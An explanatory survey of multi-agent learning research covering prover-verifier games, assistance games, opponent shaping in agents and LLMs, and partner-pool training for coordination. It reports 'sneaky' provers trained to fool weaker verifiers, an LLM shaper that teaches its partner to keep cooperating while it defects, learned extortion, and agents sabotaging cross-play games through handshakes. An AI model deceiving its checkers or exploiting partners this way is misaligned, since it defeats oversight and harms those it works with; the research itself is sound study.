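A protocol for checking answers is also a convention between a sender and a receiver. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two agents to develop one. The verifier has limited abilities and must answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover is more capable. It sees the problem and sends the verifier a message, but it is rewarded only for getting the verifier to say yes. The verifier's loss is −ln p(correct answer) and the prover's is −ln p(yes), where p is the probability the verifier assigns to an answer.

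The two agents, a prover and a verifier, have the same interest when the correct answer is yes and opposite interests when it is no. The intended convention is a protocol that is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier of a yes that is correct, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a yes that is incorrect.

For example, the verifier may have to say whether an image contains a blue plus sign but be able to look at only part of the image. The prover can send the coordinates of a plus. If the verifier looks there and says yes only when it finds one, the protocol is complete and sound, but if it says yes whenever it receives coordinates, the prover can fool it.

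Whether the agents have a reason to learn such a protocol depends on the order of three events: the prover fixes its strategy, the verifier fixes its strategy, and the problem appears. If one agent fixes its strategy first, it anticipates the other's best reply, and the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If neither goes first, they look for a Nash equilibrium. The different orderings give eight versions of the game.

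| Order of events | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both agents together, problem | Yes | No | The agents ignore each other |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover sends useless messages |
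| Problem, both agents together | No | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier ignores the prover |

In the last four versions, the verifier chooses its strategy after the problem is given. It can then minimise its loss without using the message, by adopting "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that problem. It therefore has no reason to learn to check proofs. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier. Avoiding it requires the verifier to choose a strategy that must work on problems it has not yet seen.

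If the prover leads and the problem comes last, the prover does best to reveal nothing. Suppose that half of the correct answers are yes and that the verifier can't solve the problems alone. After useless messages, the verifier gives yes a probability of 0.5 every time, and the prover's average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If informative messages moved that probability to 0.8 for half of the problems and 0.2 for the other half, the prover's average loss would rise to 0.92, because the drop to 0.2 would add more loss than the rise to 0.8 would remove.

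A verifier that leads can remove this incentive by committing to check the coordinates and say yes only if it finds a plus. The prover's best reply is then to send correct coordinates whenever there is a plus, and it can't gain from lying when there isn't one, so the verifier always answers correctly. A protocol that isn't sound and complete therefore can't be an equilibrium, because the verifier could lower its loss by committing to this one instead. The proof assumes that the verifier can carry out a suitable checking rule and that the prover finds its best reply.

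When the agents choose at the same time, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the prover sends useless messages and the verifier ignores them. The prover has no reason to send useful messages that won't be read, and the verifier has no reason to read useless ones. As with partial pooling, both agents have to change before either benefits.

### What the prover-verifier experiments show

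Anil and colleagues first analysed a small game in which the input is 0 or 1 and the prover wants the verifier to answer 1. The prover can send message 1 only if the input is 1, and message 0 only if it is 0, but it can send any of several other messages in either case. Only message 1 therefore proves that the input is 1. They proved that the prover learns to send this proof and the verifier learns to require it if both agents follow their gradients simultaneously, with suitable step sizes and some entropy regularisation for the verifier. This holds for any starting point that gives every message a positive probability. If the prover leads, it learns to send only the messages available for either input.

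They then trained neural networks on this game and on the search for a plus. The verifier might have learned to recognise some accidental pattern in that prover's messages, so high accuracy during training would not have proved that the protocol was sound. To test this, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. As a harder test, they also adjusted the messages directly to make the verifier output yes.

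The frozen verifiers accepted every true case and rejected every false one, except that in the search for a plus they had an error rate of about 1% when the researchers optimised the messages directly. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers accepted every case, true or false. Without a prover that sometimes tried to mislead them, they had learned to accept the prover's messages without checking them.

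The researchers looked for an equilibrium of the version in which both agents choose at the same time, because making the verifier lead would mean working out how a follower will respond, which takes a lot of computation. They then used the tests with a frozen verifier to check whether the equilibrium they had found was a good one. The results show that training can find a sound protocol, but they are scores for trained verifiers, so they don't measure what share of runs succeed. Both tasks are also simple enough that people know in advance what a good proof looks like.

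*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies the idea to language models. One model plays the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it is meant to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier learns to tell the two kinds of solution apart by training on an equal mixture of them. Success requires only that no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool the verifier, which is weaker than soundness against every possible prover.

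In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model, the solver, answers a problem, and another, the translator, writes a proof of the answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. It is given the correct answer in advance so that it knows what to avoid without solving the problem. The paper proves that when the verifier leads, the agents are at an equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful to the solver and the protocol is complete and sound.

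### Learning what a person's actions mean

An assistant that works with a person has a similar problem, but the two want the same thing. In an assistance game, the person knows what they want and the assistant has to infer it from what they do. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a version with many rounds, where the person's preference can change from one round to the next. In each round, the person acts, and the assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

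The person's action can be useful in itself as well as informative. Someone who reaches for a pan has started to cook and has also shown what they want. If the action has no value of its own and each preference has one right response, the interaction becomes Lewis's signaling game with the person as the sender.

A joint policy consists of a rule for the person, from preferences to actions, and a rule for the assistant, from the person's actions to responses. Over T rounds, the pair's assistance regret is

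α × (total reward of the best fixed joint policy) − (total reward the pair received),

where α is the share of the best reward that the pair should match. If regret grows more slowly than T, the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least that share, apart from a shortfall that shrinks towards zero. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning rules that achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

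There are usually too many joint policies to find the best one by trying them all. With only ten preferences, five actions for the person and five responses for the assistant, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. The researchers simplify the search by treating the assistant's rule as a menu. Each item pairs one of the person's actions with the assistant's response to it, and the person picks the best item for their current preference. A new item adds less to a long menu than to a short one, because the long menu may already contain something as good. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and there are efficient methods for choosing sets that have it.

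These methods first solve an easier problem in which the menu can contain fractions of an item, then randomly round the fractions to whole items. Suppose any of k items would satisfy a preference and the solution includes 1/k of each. In the easier problem, this fully satisfies the preference. But if the method then includes each item independently with probability 1/k, the menu contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This is 75% for two items and 70% for three, and falls towards 1 − 1/e as k grows.

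No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever giving a false yes. The proof is based on a known hard problem. For example, a person might have k buttons and need a different tool each time, and the assistant can respond to each button by bringing one of many toolboxes. The best code assigns toolboxes that together contain as many of the tools as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best coverage, so an efficient assistant that guaranteed more would solve a problem thought to be intractable.

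The limit applies to algorithms that must work for every game, including very large ones, so a pair can still learn a perfect code in a small game. The guarantee also allows a poor code, since partial pooling with three states earns 2/3 of the best reward, which is more than the guaranteed 63%.

### Who adapts to whom

The person and the assistant learn in different ways to reach the guarantee. The person uses an algorithm that computes a good joint policy, follows their own half of it, and rarely changes that policy. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each of the person's actions, and each learner adapts quickly when the best response changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret is at most the regret of the joint policies the person computes, plus the regret added while the assistant catches up after each change, plus a small term for an unusually large number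 of changes.

The number of times the person changes policy grows roughly as √T. An assistant that must follow p changes has regret of about √(Tp), so the total regret grows as about T^(3/4). If the person can tell the assistant about each change, the regret grows only as about √T. To do this, they need a code for announcing new policies, which is a convention they must share before they start.

The person has to know how rewards depend on both agents' actions and run a complicated algorithm, whereas the assistant only needs to know its own options and see the rewards. The result is a theorem about two algorithms, and real people may change their habits too often for it to apply. The theorem also assumes that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on how the pair plays. With three preferences and two signals, an opponent who chose each preference after studying the pair's past play could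 limit the pair to success in half of the rounds on average, while the best fixed code would have succeeded in at least two thirds.

In both the assistance game and the verifier-first game, one agent leads by holding its strategy steady while the other adapts to it. When the agents share a reward, either can lead in principle, because the best outcome for one is the best for both. When their interests conflict, the choice of leader matters, because a verifier that leads gives the prover a reason to send proofs, while a prover that leads has a reason to hide what it knows.

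A designer who controls the sender can use the same idea to prevent partial pooling. If the sender uses a fixed one-to-one code from the start, each signal comes from only one state, so only one action ever adds balls to each of the receiver's urns. The receiver therefore learns the code with probability 1, even if some states are rare. The designer also chooses which perfect code the pair will use. But if the fixed code uses one signal for two states, the receiver can at best learn that flawed code.

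## Meta-learning and agents that anticipate each other's learning

A verifier that commits to a checking rule relies on the prover to adapt to it. Agents can also account for a partner's adaptation while both are still learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping because one agent influences what the other learns, though the "opponent" may want the same outcome.

The methods come from meta-learning, or learning to learn, which has two meanings here. In one, the learning rule predicts all the agents' next updates and differentiates through them, calculating how a small change in one agent's policy now would alter everyone's policies after those updates. In the other, a single policy with a memory trains over many episodes with varied or changing partners, and learns to adjust to each partner by using what it remembers rather than by updating its weights.

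### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test is a prisoner's dilemma that the same two agents play repeatedly. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used these payoffs, listed for the agent that chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

Each agent remembers only the previous round, so its policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible previous outcomes. A reward received one round later counts for 0.96 as much.

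The intended convention is reciprocal cooperation. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. Two tit-for-tat agents get −1 per round, while two agents that always defect get −2. Both pairs are in equilibrium. Two agents that always cooperate are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting.

Ordinary learners usually end up defecting. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 in the current round whatever the partner does, and a partner's cooperation raises it by 2. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the agent has cooperated and q after it has defected. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if 0.96 × 2(p − q) is above 1, so p must exceed q by about 52 percentage points. If p and q are uniformly random, only about 11% of partners are that responsive. With any other partner the agent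 learns to defect, which leaves the partner with no reason to cooperate either.

### Looking ahead through the next update

Suppose that two agents have one policy parameter each, x and y, and that their expected rewards are V and W. If both take an ordinary gradient step of size η, the parameters become

x′ = x + η ∂V/∂x and y′ = y + η ∂W/∂y.

An agent that looks one step ahead adjusts x to raise V(x′, y′), its reward after both updates. By the chain rule, the slope it follows is

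∂V/∂x + η (∂²V/∂x²)(∂V/∂x) + η (∂²W/∂x∂y)(∂V/∂y),

where the first derivatives are taken at the new policies and the second derivatives at the old ones.

The current-policy part, ∂V/∂x, is an ordinary gradient. The own-learning part, which contains ∂²V/∂x², accounts for how x changes the agent's own next update. The peer-learning part, which contains ∂²W/∂x∂y, accounts for how x changes the partner's next update, multiplied by how much the partner's policy affects V. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meta-MAPG, which has corresponding parts for longer chains of updates and more agents, and estimates them from sampled episodes. During training, Meta-MAPG needs the partners' parameters or an estimate of them.

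At an equilibrium where each agent's reward has zero slope in its own parameter, the own-learning part is zero because ∂V/∂x is one of its factors. The peer-learning part has the factor ∂V/∂y instead, which can be large even when neither agent can gain by changing only its own parameter.

The stag hunt used so far has an equilibrium at which each agent hunts stag 75% of the time. The ordinary slope, 4y − 3, is zero there. But the agent's reward rises by 4x = 3 per unit of y, and the partner's slope, 4x − 3, rises by 4 per unit of x. With η = 0.1, the peer-learning part is 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2, which pushes the agent towards stag. This equilibrium lies on the boundary between the two basins, so a small push can decide where a run ends.

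LOLA, an earlier method by Foerster and colleagues, also uses a peer-learning correction. It adds the correction to the ordinary gradient, leaves out the own-learning part, and evaluates all derivatives at the current policies. In the stag hunt with η = 0.1, LOLA updates x in the direction 4y − 3 + 1.6x. If both agents start with a 60% chance of hunting stag, the ordinary gradient is −0.6 and the correction is 0.96, so they learn to hunt stag instead of hare. The boundary between the stag and hare basins moves from x + y = 1.5 to about 1.07, and the stag basin grows from 12.5% of the starting points to about 43%.

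In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents with each method. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, and pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also scored how often agents played tit-for-tat, at 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for ordinary learners. These scores can't be the share of pairs that learned to cooperate, because if a fifth of the ordinary pairs had cooperated, their average reward would have been about −1.8 rather than −1.98.

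### How much the success rate improves

Shcherbinin and colleagues measured how often Meta-MAPG reaches the target. They removed one correction at a time and trained each version from the same 100 random seeds. The table gives success rates with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Method | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% (19–36%) | 8% (4–15%) |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% (19–36%) | 8% (4–15%) |
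| Peer-learning correction only | 42% (33–52%) | 32% (24–42%) |
| Both corrections | 42% (33–52%) | 37% (28–47%) |

The own-learning correction made no difference by itself. The gain came from the peer-learning correction, and the difference between 32% and 37% is too small to show that combining the two helped any further.

The stag hunt intervals overlap slightly, but the grid of starting policies gives stronger evidence. The share of the grid that led to stag rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. At 72 points, learning went from failing in most runs to succeeding in at least half, and no point changed the other way. Most of these points lie along the old boundary between failure and success. Bigger steps alone don't explain the gain, since ordinary learning with steps of a similar size succeeded only 27.2% of the time.

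A stronger correction helped more. When Shcherbinin and colleagues multiplied the correction by a factor λ, the share of starting points on the grid that led to the intended convention rose from 29.8% at λ = 0 to 62.8% at λ = 5. Even at λ = 5, more than a third led to the wrong convention.

They also prove that a weak correction enlarges the certified attraction region around a target equilibrium if it satisfies an alignment condition, roughly that the correction pulls agents near the target towards it. On the stag hunt grid, the correction pointed mostly towards mutual cooperation, but they didn't measure the condition itself. A designer can't force the condition to hold in a new game.

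The correction has a drawback, which is that it may not vanish at an equilibrium. If it stays on, learning can settle at a point near the equilibrium that isn't an equilibrium of the original game. The remedy is a "shape-then-cool" schedule,

φₙ₊₁ = φₙ + αₙ(v(φₙ) + λₙM(φₙ)),

where M is the correction. After a handoff time T, the designer sets λ to zero or lowers it fast enough that the sum of αₙλₙ stays finite. If the agents are in the certified region at the handoff and remain there, they converge to the target with probability 1.

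In 80 stag hunt runs per method, ordinary learning succeeded 31.25% of the time, constant correction 41.25%, and shape-then-cool, which later removes the correction, 42.5%. Removing the correction therefore didn't undo the gain, but leaving it on did no visible harm. The reason to use shape-then-cool is its guarantee about the endpoint, which covers only runs that have already found the right region.

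### Wrong predictions about the partner

Look-ahead learning depends on a forecast of the partner's update. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) varied the learning rate that LOLA assumes for the partner in a prisoner's dilemma, with 100 pairs of agents at each value. When the assumed rate was far below the true one, the agents always ended up defecting. When it was about three times the true one, they almost always cooperated. This overestimate therefore worked better than an accurate forecast, and a designer would have to find the right value by trial.

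The forecast is also wrong when both agents use LOLA, because each update treats the partner as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes this as an inconsistency and proposes learning a pair of update rules that are consistent with each other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives an example in which two LOLA agents can converge only to outcomes that are worse for both, whatever the step size, because each updates as if the other will give way. Its method combines LOLA with a rule that only responds to the partner's predicted update, so that learning converges but each agent still influences its partner.

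### From small tables to neural networks

LOLA's outcome also depends on how the policy is represented. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) applied a single LOLA update to two neural networks that had different weights but behaved identically, and the resulting policies were very different. The researchers also rewrote the five parameters of the prisoner's dilemma policy in new coordinates that could still express every policy. LOLA had found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs with suitable settings under the original parameters, but it never found it in the new coordinates.

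This is especially a problem for an agent that can only observe its partner's actions. It has to guess a policy that fits those actions, and two guesses that fit equally well can lead to different updates.

Their alternative, POLA, chooses the new policy that minimises

loss after the partner's update + β × change in behaviour,

where the loss is the negative of the agent's reward and β sets how strongly the rule discourages large changes. The rule predicts the partner's update in the same way. Because everything in the formula depends on behaviour and not on weights, two networks that behave identically also do so after the update. Zhao and colleagues prove this for cases where the formula has a single best solution.

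The exact update is usually too hard to compute, but approximations worked well in small dilemmas. They found tit-for-tat whether policies were stored as tables or neural networks, and kept most of their success in the new coordinates. In ten runs with networks that remembered the whole game, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a partner that always defects, while LOLA agents often learned to defect against everyone. POLA needs many simulated games for each update and has more settings to tune.

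Results on larger tasks have been less encouraging. Shcherbinin and colleagues added approximate own- and peer-learning corrections to PPO and tested them on several tasks, including Overcooked. In Overcooked, a counter separated the two cooks, so neither could make soup alone. The median reward was zero for all five versions, and ordinary PPO had four successful runs while the peer-learning correction had one.

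The version with a fixed handoff halfway through training failed in all 25 runs. The agents had probably not reached a region from which ordinary learning could succeed, in which case the convergence theorem gives no guarantee. The other tasks didn't show a difference between the methods. In a prisoner's dilemma with neural networks, for example, every run of every version ended in mutual defection.

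### Adapting to a partner within an episode

An agent that adapts through its memory doesn't need a formula for how its partner learns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. The agents played prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds, using a recurrent network to keep track of everything that had happened so far. In each round, both agents scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and its partner scored −1.

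A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed partner with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agent had to work out from its partner's play which kind it was facing.

Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard policy-gradient method and with a new one that trains a network to predict the game and uses the predictions to choose actions. Weis and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only with another learner, and also when they had the full mixture but were told at the start whom they were facing.

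To explain these results, the researchers built up the behaviour in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed partners. It learned to identify a partner's habits within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the benefit for itself.
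3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

Agents therefore need the varied partners to learn to adapt, and one agent can influence another because the other adapts. An agent that knows its partner's identity from the start has less need to adapt to what it sees, so its partner has less influence over it.

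With the standard policy-gradient method, pairs in the third stage first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the seed. The main results are averages over ten seeds in one game, so they don't show the success rate in other games.

### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can influence how another learns. Both agents were copies of a model with about two billion parameters, and each move was a single token. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper, the agent trained to influence it, updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them. The shaper saw the latest moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far, so it could learn how its behaviour in one episode affected its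 partner in the next.

In the stag hunt, nine of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare. When one agent was a shaper, all five runs settled on stag. The Wilson interval for the share of runs that reach stag is 2% to 40% without a shaper and 57% to 100% with one, so the improvement is clear despite the small number of runs.

They also tested a "cooperative" prisoner's dilemma in which they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome. The partner kept the usual payoffs. All runs ended in mutual cooperation, whereas all pairs of ordinary learners had defected. This result depended on the change in payoff. With the usual payoffs, the shaper taught its partner to keep cooperating while the shaper defected, so the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10. Two ordinary learners would have earned 1 each.

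A third game, chicken, has two opposite conventions. In each, one agent swerves and gets 1 while the other goes straight and gets 3. Ordinary pairs reached either convention, but a shaper always reached the one in which it got 3.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar problems with other language models. Ordinary training drove models from several families towards greedy policies in a set of social dilemmas. The paper adapts a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which produced agents that cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors, and resisted even agents trained specifically to exploit them.

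### Update rules found by training

Researchers can train a neural network to act as a shaping rule instead of deriving one. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DUOS. After each match, the network takes the agent's own record of play as input and outputs how much to raise or lower the probability of each action in each situation. It has no access to the partner's parameters or payoffs. Training searches for the rule that gives an agent the most reward over a lifetime of 100 matches, with each lifetime starting from a random policy. The partners were copies of the agent in 40% of lifetimes, ordinary learners in 40%, and agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect in the rest.

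In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting rule produces very different behavior with different partners. By the end of a lifetime with a DUOS agent, an ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with the DUOS agent's final policy fixed from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how the agent's policy changed over time and not on the final policy alone. Two DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds, and agents from separate training runs did about as well together.

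However, the training objective partly explains this cooperation. In matches between copies, Lee and colleagues gave each agent the average of the two agents' rewards. Mutual cooperation produces the highest average, so the objective directly favoured it.

The rule from the prisoner's dilemma transferred only partly to other games. In a stag hunt tournament it came fifth of seven, although it earned more than its opponent in every pairing. In this game an agent can earn more than its partner only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and both then miss the higher payoff from hunting stag together. In chicken, other shapers that had trained only against ordinary learners kept going straight. The DUOS agent didn't yield either, so they mostly crashed. In a larger game about collecting coins, where DUOS had to use a simpler kind of rule, training produced ordinary policy-gradient learning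 with no sign of shaping.

### When shaping helps the group

Opponent shaping can raise the odds of reaching a better convention in small games, but no result guarantees this in general, and the evidence from harder tasks is weak. How shaping affects the partner depends on the shaper's reward. In the stag hunt, the best outcome for the shaper is also the best for its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper gains most when it defects while its partner keeps cooperating. Kim and colleagues saw this with Meta-MAPG, where the trained agent cooperated at first and then took advantage of a partner that had learned to cooperate. In a task with a shared reward, the part of Meta-MAPG that accounts for the partner's learning added little, because the partner was already learning to help.

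A designer who controls all the agents can give the shaper a reward that includes the partner's interests, then check both agents' rewards separately. If an agent will meet outsiders, the designer should also test it against partners trained to exploit it. Freezing the agent's weights is only a partial defence. Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent, but it still learned within each game, and its new partner learned to extort it.

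## Training in populations

Agents learn to adapt when they train with many kinds of partners, and a population is the usual way to provide them. Changing partners also prevents different pairs from settling on different conventions. If twenty drivers are divided into ten pairs and meet only within their pair, some pairs can settle on the left and others on the right. If the same drivers meet at random, those on the more common side have fewer collisions, so all twenty end up on the same side.

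Which side a population chooses is still a matter of chance, so a second population may choose the other. Rotating partners makes agreement within a population more likely, but it doesn't steer the population towards the intended convention.

The word "population" has several meanings in this research. In population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, many copies of a learner train in parallel with different settings, such as the learning rate. From time to time, the weakest copies take on the weights and settings of the strongest, with the settings slightly changed. This tunes the learner, and the copies need not play with each other. A population can also be a partner pool, made up of trained agents that a new agent learns to play with, or a learning society, in which all the agents learn at once by playing with each other.

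### Training with a pool of partners

The best-known recipe for a partner pool is Fictitious Co-Play, a 2021 method from DJ Strouse and colleagues. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe how it builds the pool, which then serves to train a new agent:

1. Train many pairs in self-play, each from a different random seed, so that they can settle on different conventions.
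2. Save copies of each pair from the start, middle and end of training. The early copies play badly, which prepares the new agent for unskilled partners.
3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from them.

The new agent learns a best response to the pool, which is the policy π that maximises

(1/m) Σ J(π, πᵢ),

where π₁ to πₘ are the partners and J is the reward that two policies earn together. Because the partners no longer learn, ordinary reinforcement learning is appropriate again. The new agent usually needs a memory, so that it can adapt to its partner during the game.

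The agent may still fail with a partner whose convention is missing from the pool. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score 1 point if they match. They play two rounds and see each other's first choice before the second. Each partner pulls the same lever in both rounds, so the agent only has to copy its partner's first choice in the second round.

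Agents trained with five such partners scored an average of 1.2 with them, because they had a one-in-five chance of matching in the first round and always matched in the second. When tested with partners for all ten levers, the same agents averaged only 0.6. They had learned to copy a partner only on the five levers they knew from training.

Hammond and colleagues address this by relabelling the levers at random in each training game, so that five partners provide experience of all ten levers. The agents then averaged 1.1 in both training and testing. In Hanabi, where the colours are interchangeable, agents trained with six partners from one population averaged 13.1 with unfamiliar partners without relabelling and 15.4 with it. Relabelling lowered the score with a different population that relies on explicit colour hints, probably because the agents trained with relabelling had learned that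 such hints are risky and gave fewer of them. The designer also has to know which parts of a game are interchangeable.

### Making the partners different

Pairs trained from different seeds may still play in much the same way. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) therefore reward the pool for variety. In each situation, they average the policies of all its agents and add a bonus to the reward proportional to the entropy of this average, which measures how evenly it spreads over the actions.

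If one driver always keeps left and another always keeps right, their average policy is 50% left and 50% right, and its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If both keep left, the entropy is zero. But two drivers who choose at random also give an entropy of 0.69, so the entropy bonus doesn't distinguish between two conventions and none. Only the task reward does, because an agent that chooses at random would often crash into a copy of itself.

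A large bonus can therefore produce noise. In the hardest of five layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, the pool's entropy rose from 0.99 without the bonus to 1.79 with the largest one. The maximum entropy for the game's six actions is also 1.79 (ln 6), so the average policy was close to random choice.

Training the best response can go wrong too, because an agent that maximises its average reward may neglect the partners it finds difficult. Zhao and colleagues rank the partners by difficulty and choose the harder ones more often. With ten partners and probabilities proportional to rank, the hardest would appear in 18% of games and the easiest in 2%.

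### Penalising compatibility

Agents can act differently and still follow the same convention. Two pairs of cooks may divide the work the same way but walk different routes around the kitchen. A measure based on their actions counts these as different strategies, although a cook from one pair would work perfectly with a cook from the other. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) uses cross-play instead, counting two conventions as different if agents who follow one do badly with agents who follow the other.

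Their method, CoMeDi, finds conventions one at a time. Each new convention π maximises

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β M(π, π*),

where π* is the earlier convention that π works best with. The first term rewards success in self-play and the second penalises success in cross-play. The last term, M, is there because agents can exploit the penalty.

Agents can sabotage cross-play, which is play with partners they weren't trained with, by using what researchers call a handshake. For example, a cook may begin by putting a plate in an odd place. If the partner picks it up, which identifies it as one the cook was trained with, the cook cooperates. Otherwise the cook sabotages the game. The pair then seems to have a new convention, although it may cook in the same way as an earlier pair. LIPO and ADVERSITY are earlier methods that also penalise cross-play. LIPO doesn't fundamentally solve this problem,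 and ADVERSITY solves it only in games with hidden information.

CoMeDi's solution is mixed-play, in which agents begin a game with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play actions, then switch to self-play at a random moment without warning. They learn only from the rewards after the switch, so an agent that sabotages the game after an unfamiliar opening loses reward it could have earned.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents move along a line of five positions. The agents do best when they land on the same position and lose heavily if either steps off the end. The table shows how the second convention depended on β, the weight of mixed-play.

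| β | Self-play score | Cross-play with first convention | Cross-play games in which an agent stepped off | Perfect cross-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

The agents sabotaged some games by stepping off the line when they trained without mixed-play, and often repeated the first convention when mixed-play was weighted too heavily. The right weight in this game was about 0.5, and a designer would have to find it again for another game.

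They then trained agents for Overcooked and had 25 people play with each one. In a ring-shaped kitchen where players easily block each other, the CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68. The version without mixed-play averaged 2.48, an agent from a pool that varied only in its actions averaged 2.24, and a plain self-play agent averaged 2.08. With an expert human partner, the average was 3.25.

It is less clear why CoMeDi did so well. Its pool contained eight conventions, and 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first, the plain self-play convention. Yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. Nobody followed one convention throughout, so the gain may have come more from coping with departures from the usual convention than from recognising people with an unusual one.

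### How many partners are enough

A bigger pool should cover more conventions, but it takes more computation to train. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation with ScaPT, in which all the partners share most of one neural network and each has only a small output module of its own. A bonus rewards the modules for choosing different actions. Without it, they came to act almost identically, so a large pool offered no more variety than a single partner.

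Hui and colleagues used the shared network to compare pool sizes for three methods in five-player Hanabi. Two of the methods were maximum entropy training and TrajeDi, which rewards partners for producing different courses of play. The table shows average scores, out of 25, in games with 40 agents trained with other researchers' self-play methods.

| Partners in the pool | TrajeDi | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
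|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

All three methods did better with five partners than with two, but worse with 15 than with eight. Some of these declines could be noise, since each method had only four seeds. The decline was clearer in cross-play between separate runs of maximum entropy training, where the score fell from 11.0 to 6.8, with reported errors below 0.4.

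The agent that learns from the pool may also limit performance. Ni and colleagues argue that a single best response to the whole pool tends to become a generalist that plays tolerably with every partner without adapting to any of them. They group the partners by cross-play score and train a specialist for each group. During a game, their system predicts what the partner intends to do and selects the specialist for the group that the partner most resembles. In a difficult Overcooked kitchen, with pools of 5 to 75 partners, both approaches improved as the pool grew, but the specialists improved more.

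### Partners who can also adapt

An agent trained only with fixed partners learns to follow whatever convention its partner has, because it never meets a partner that would switch to a better one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) addresses this by adding partners that can adapt. It first trains fixed partners and sorts them into conventions by their cross-play scores. It then trains adaptive partners, each of which can follow several of these conventions but not all of them. The final agent trains with both kinds.

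This agent should follow a partner who can't change, and should lead a partner who can change towards the best convention that partner knows. It can't tell at first whether a partner can change, so it has to try a better convention and see whether the partner responds.

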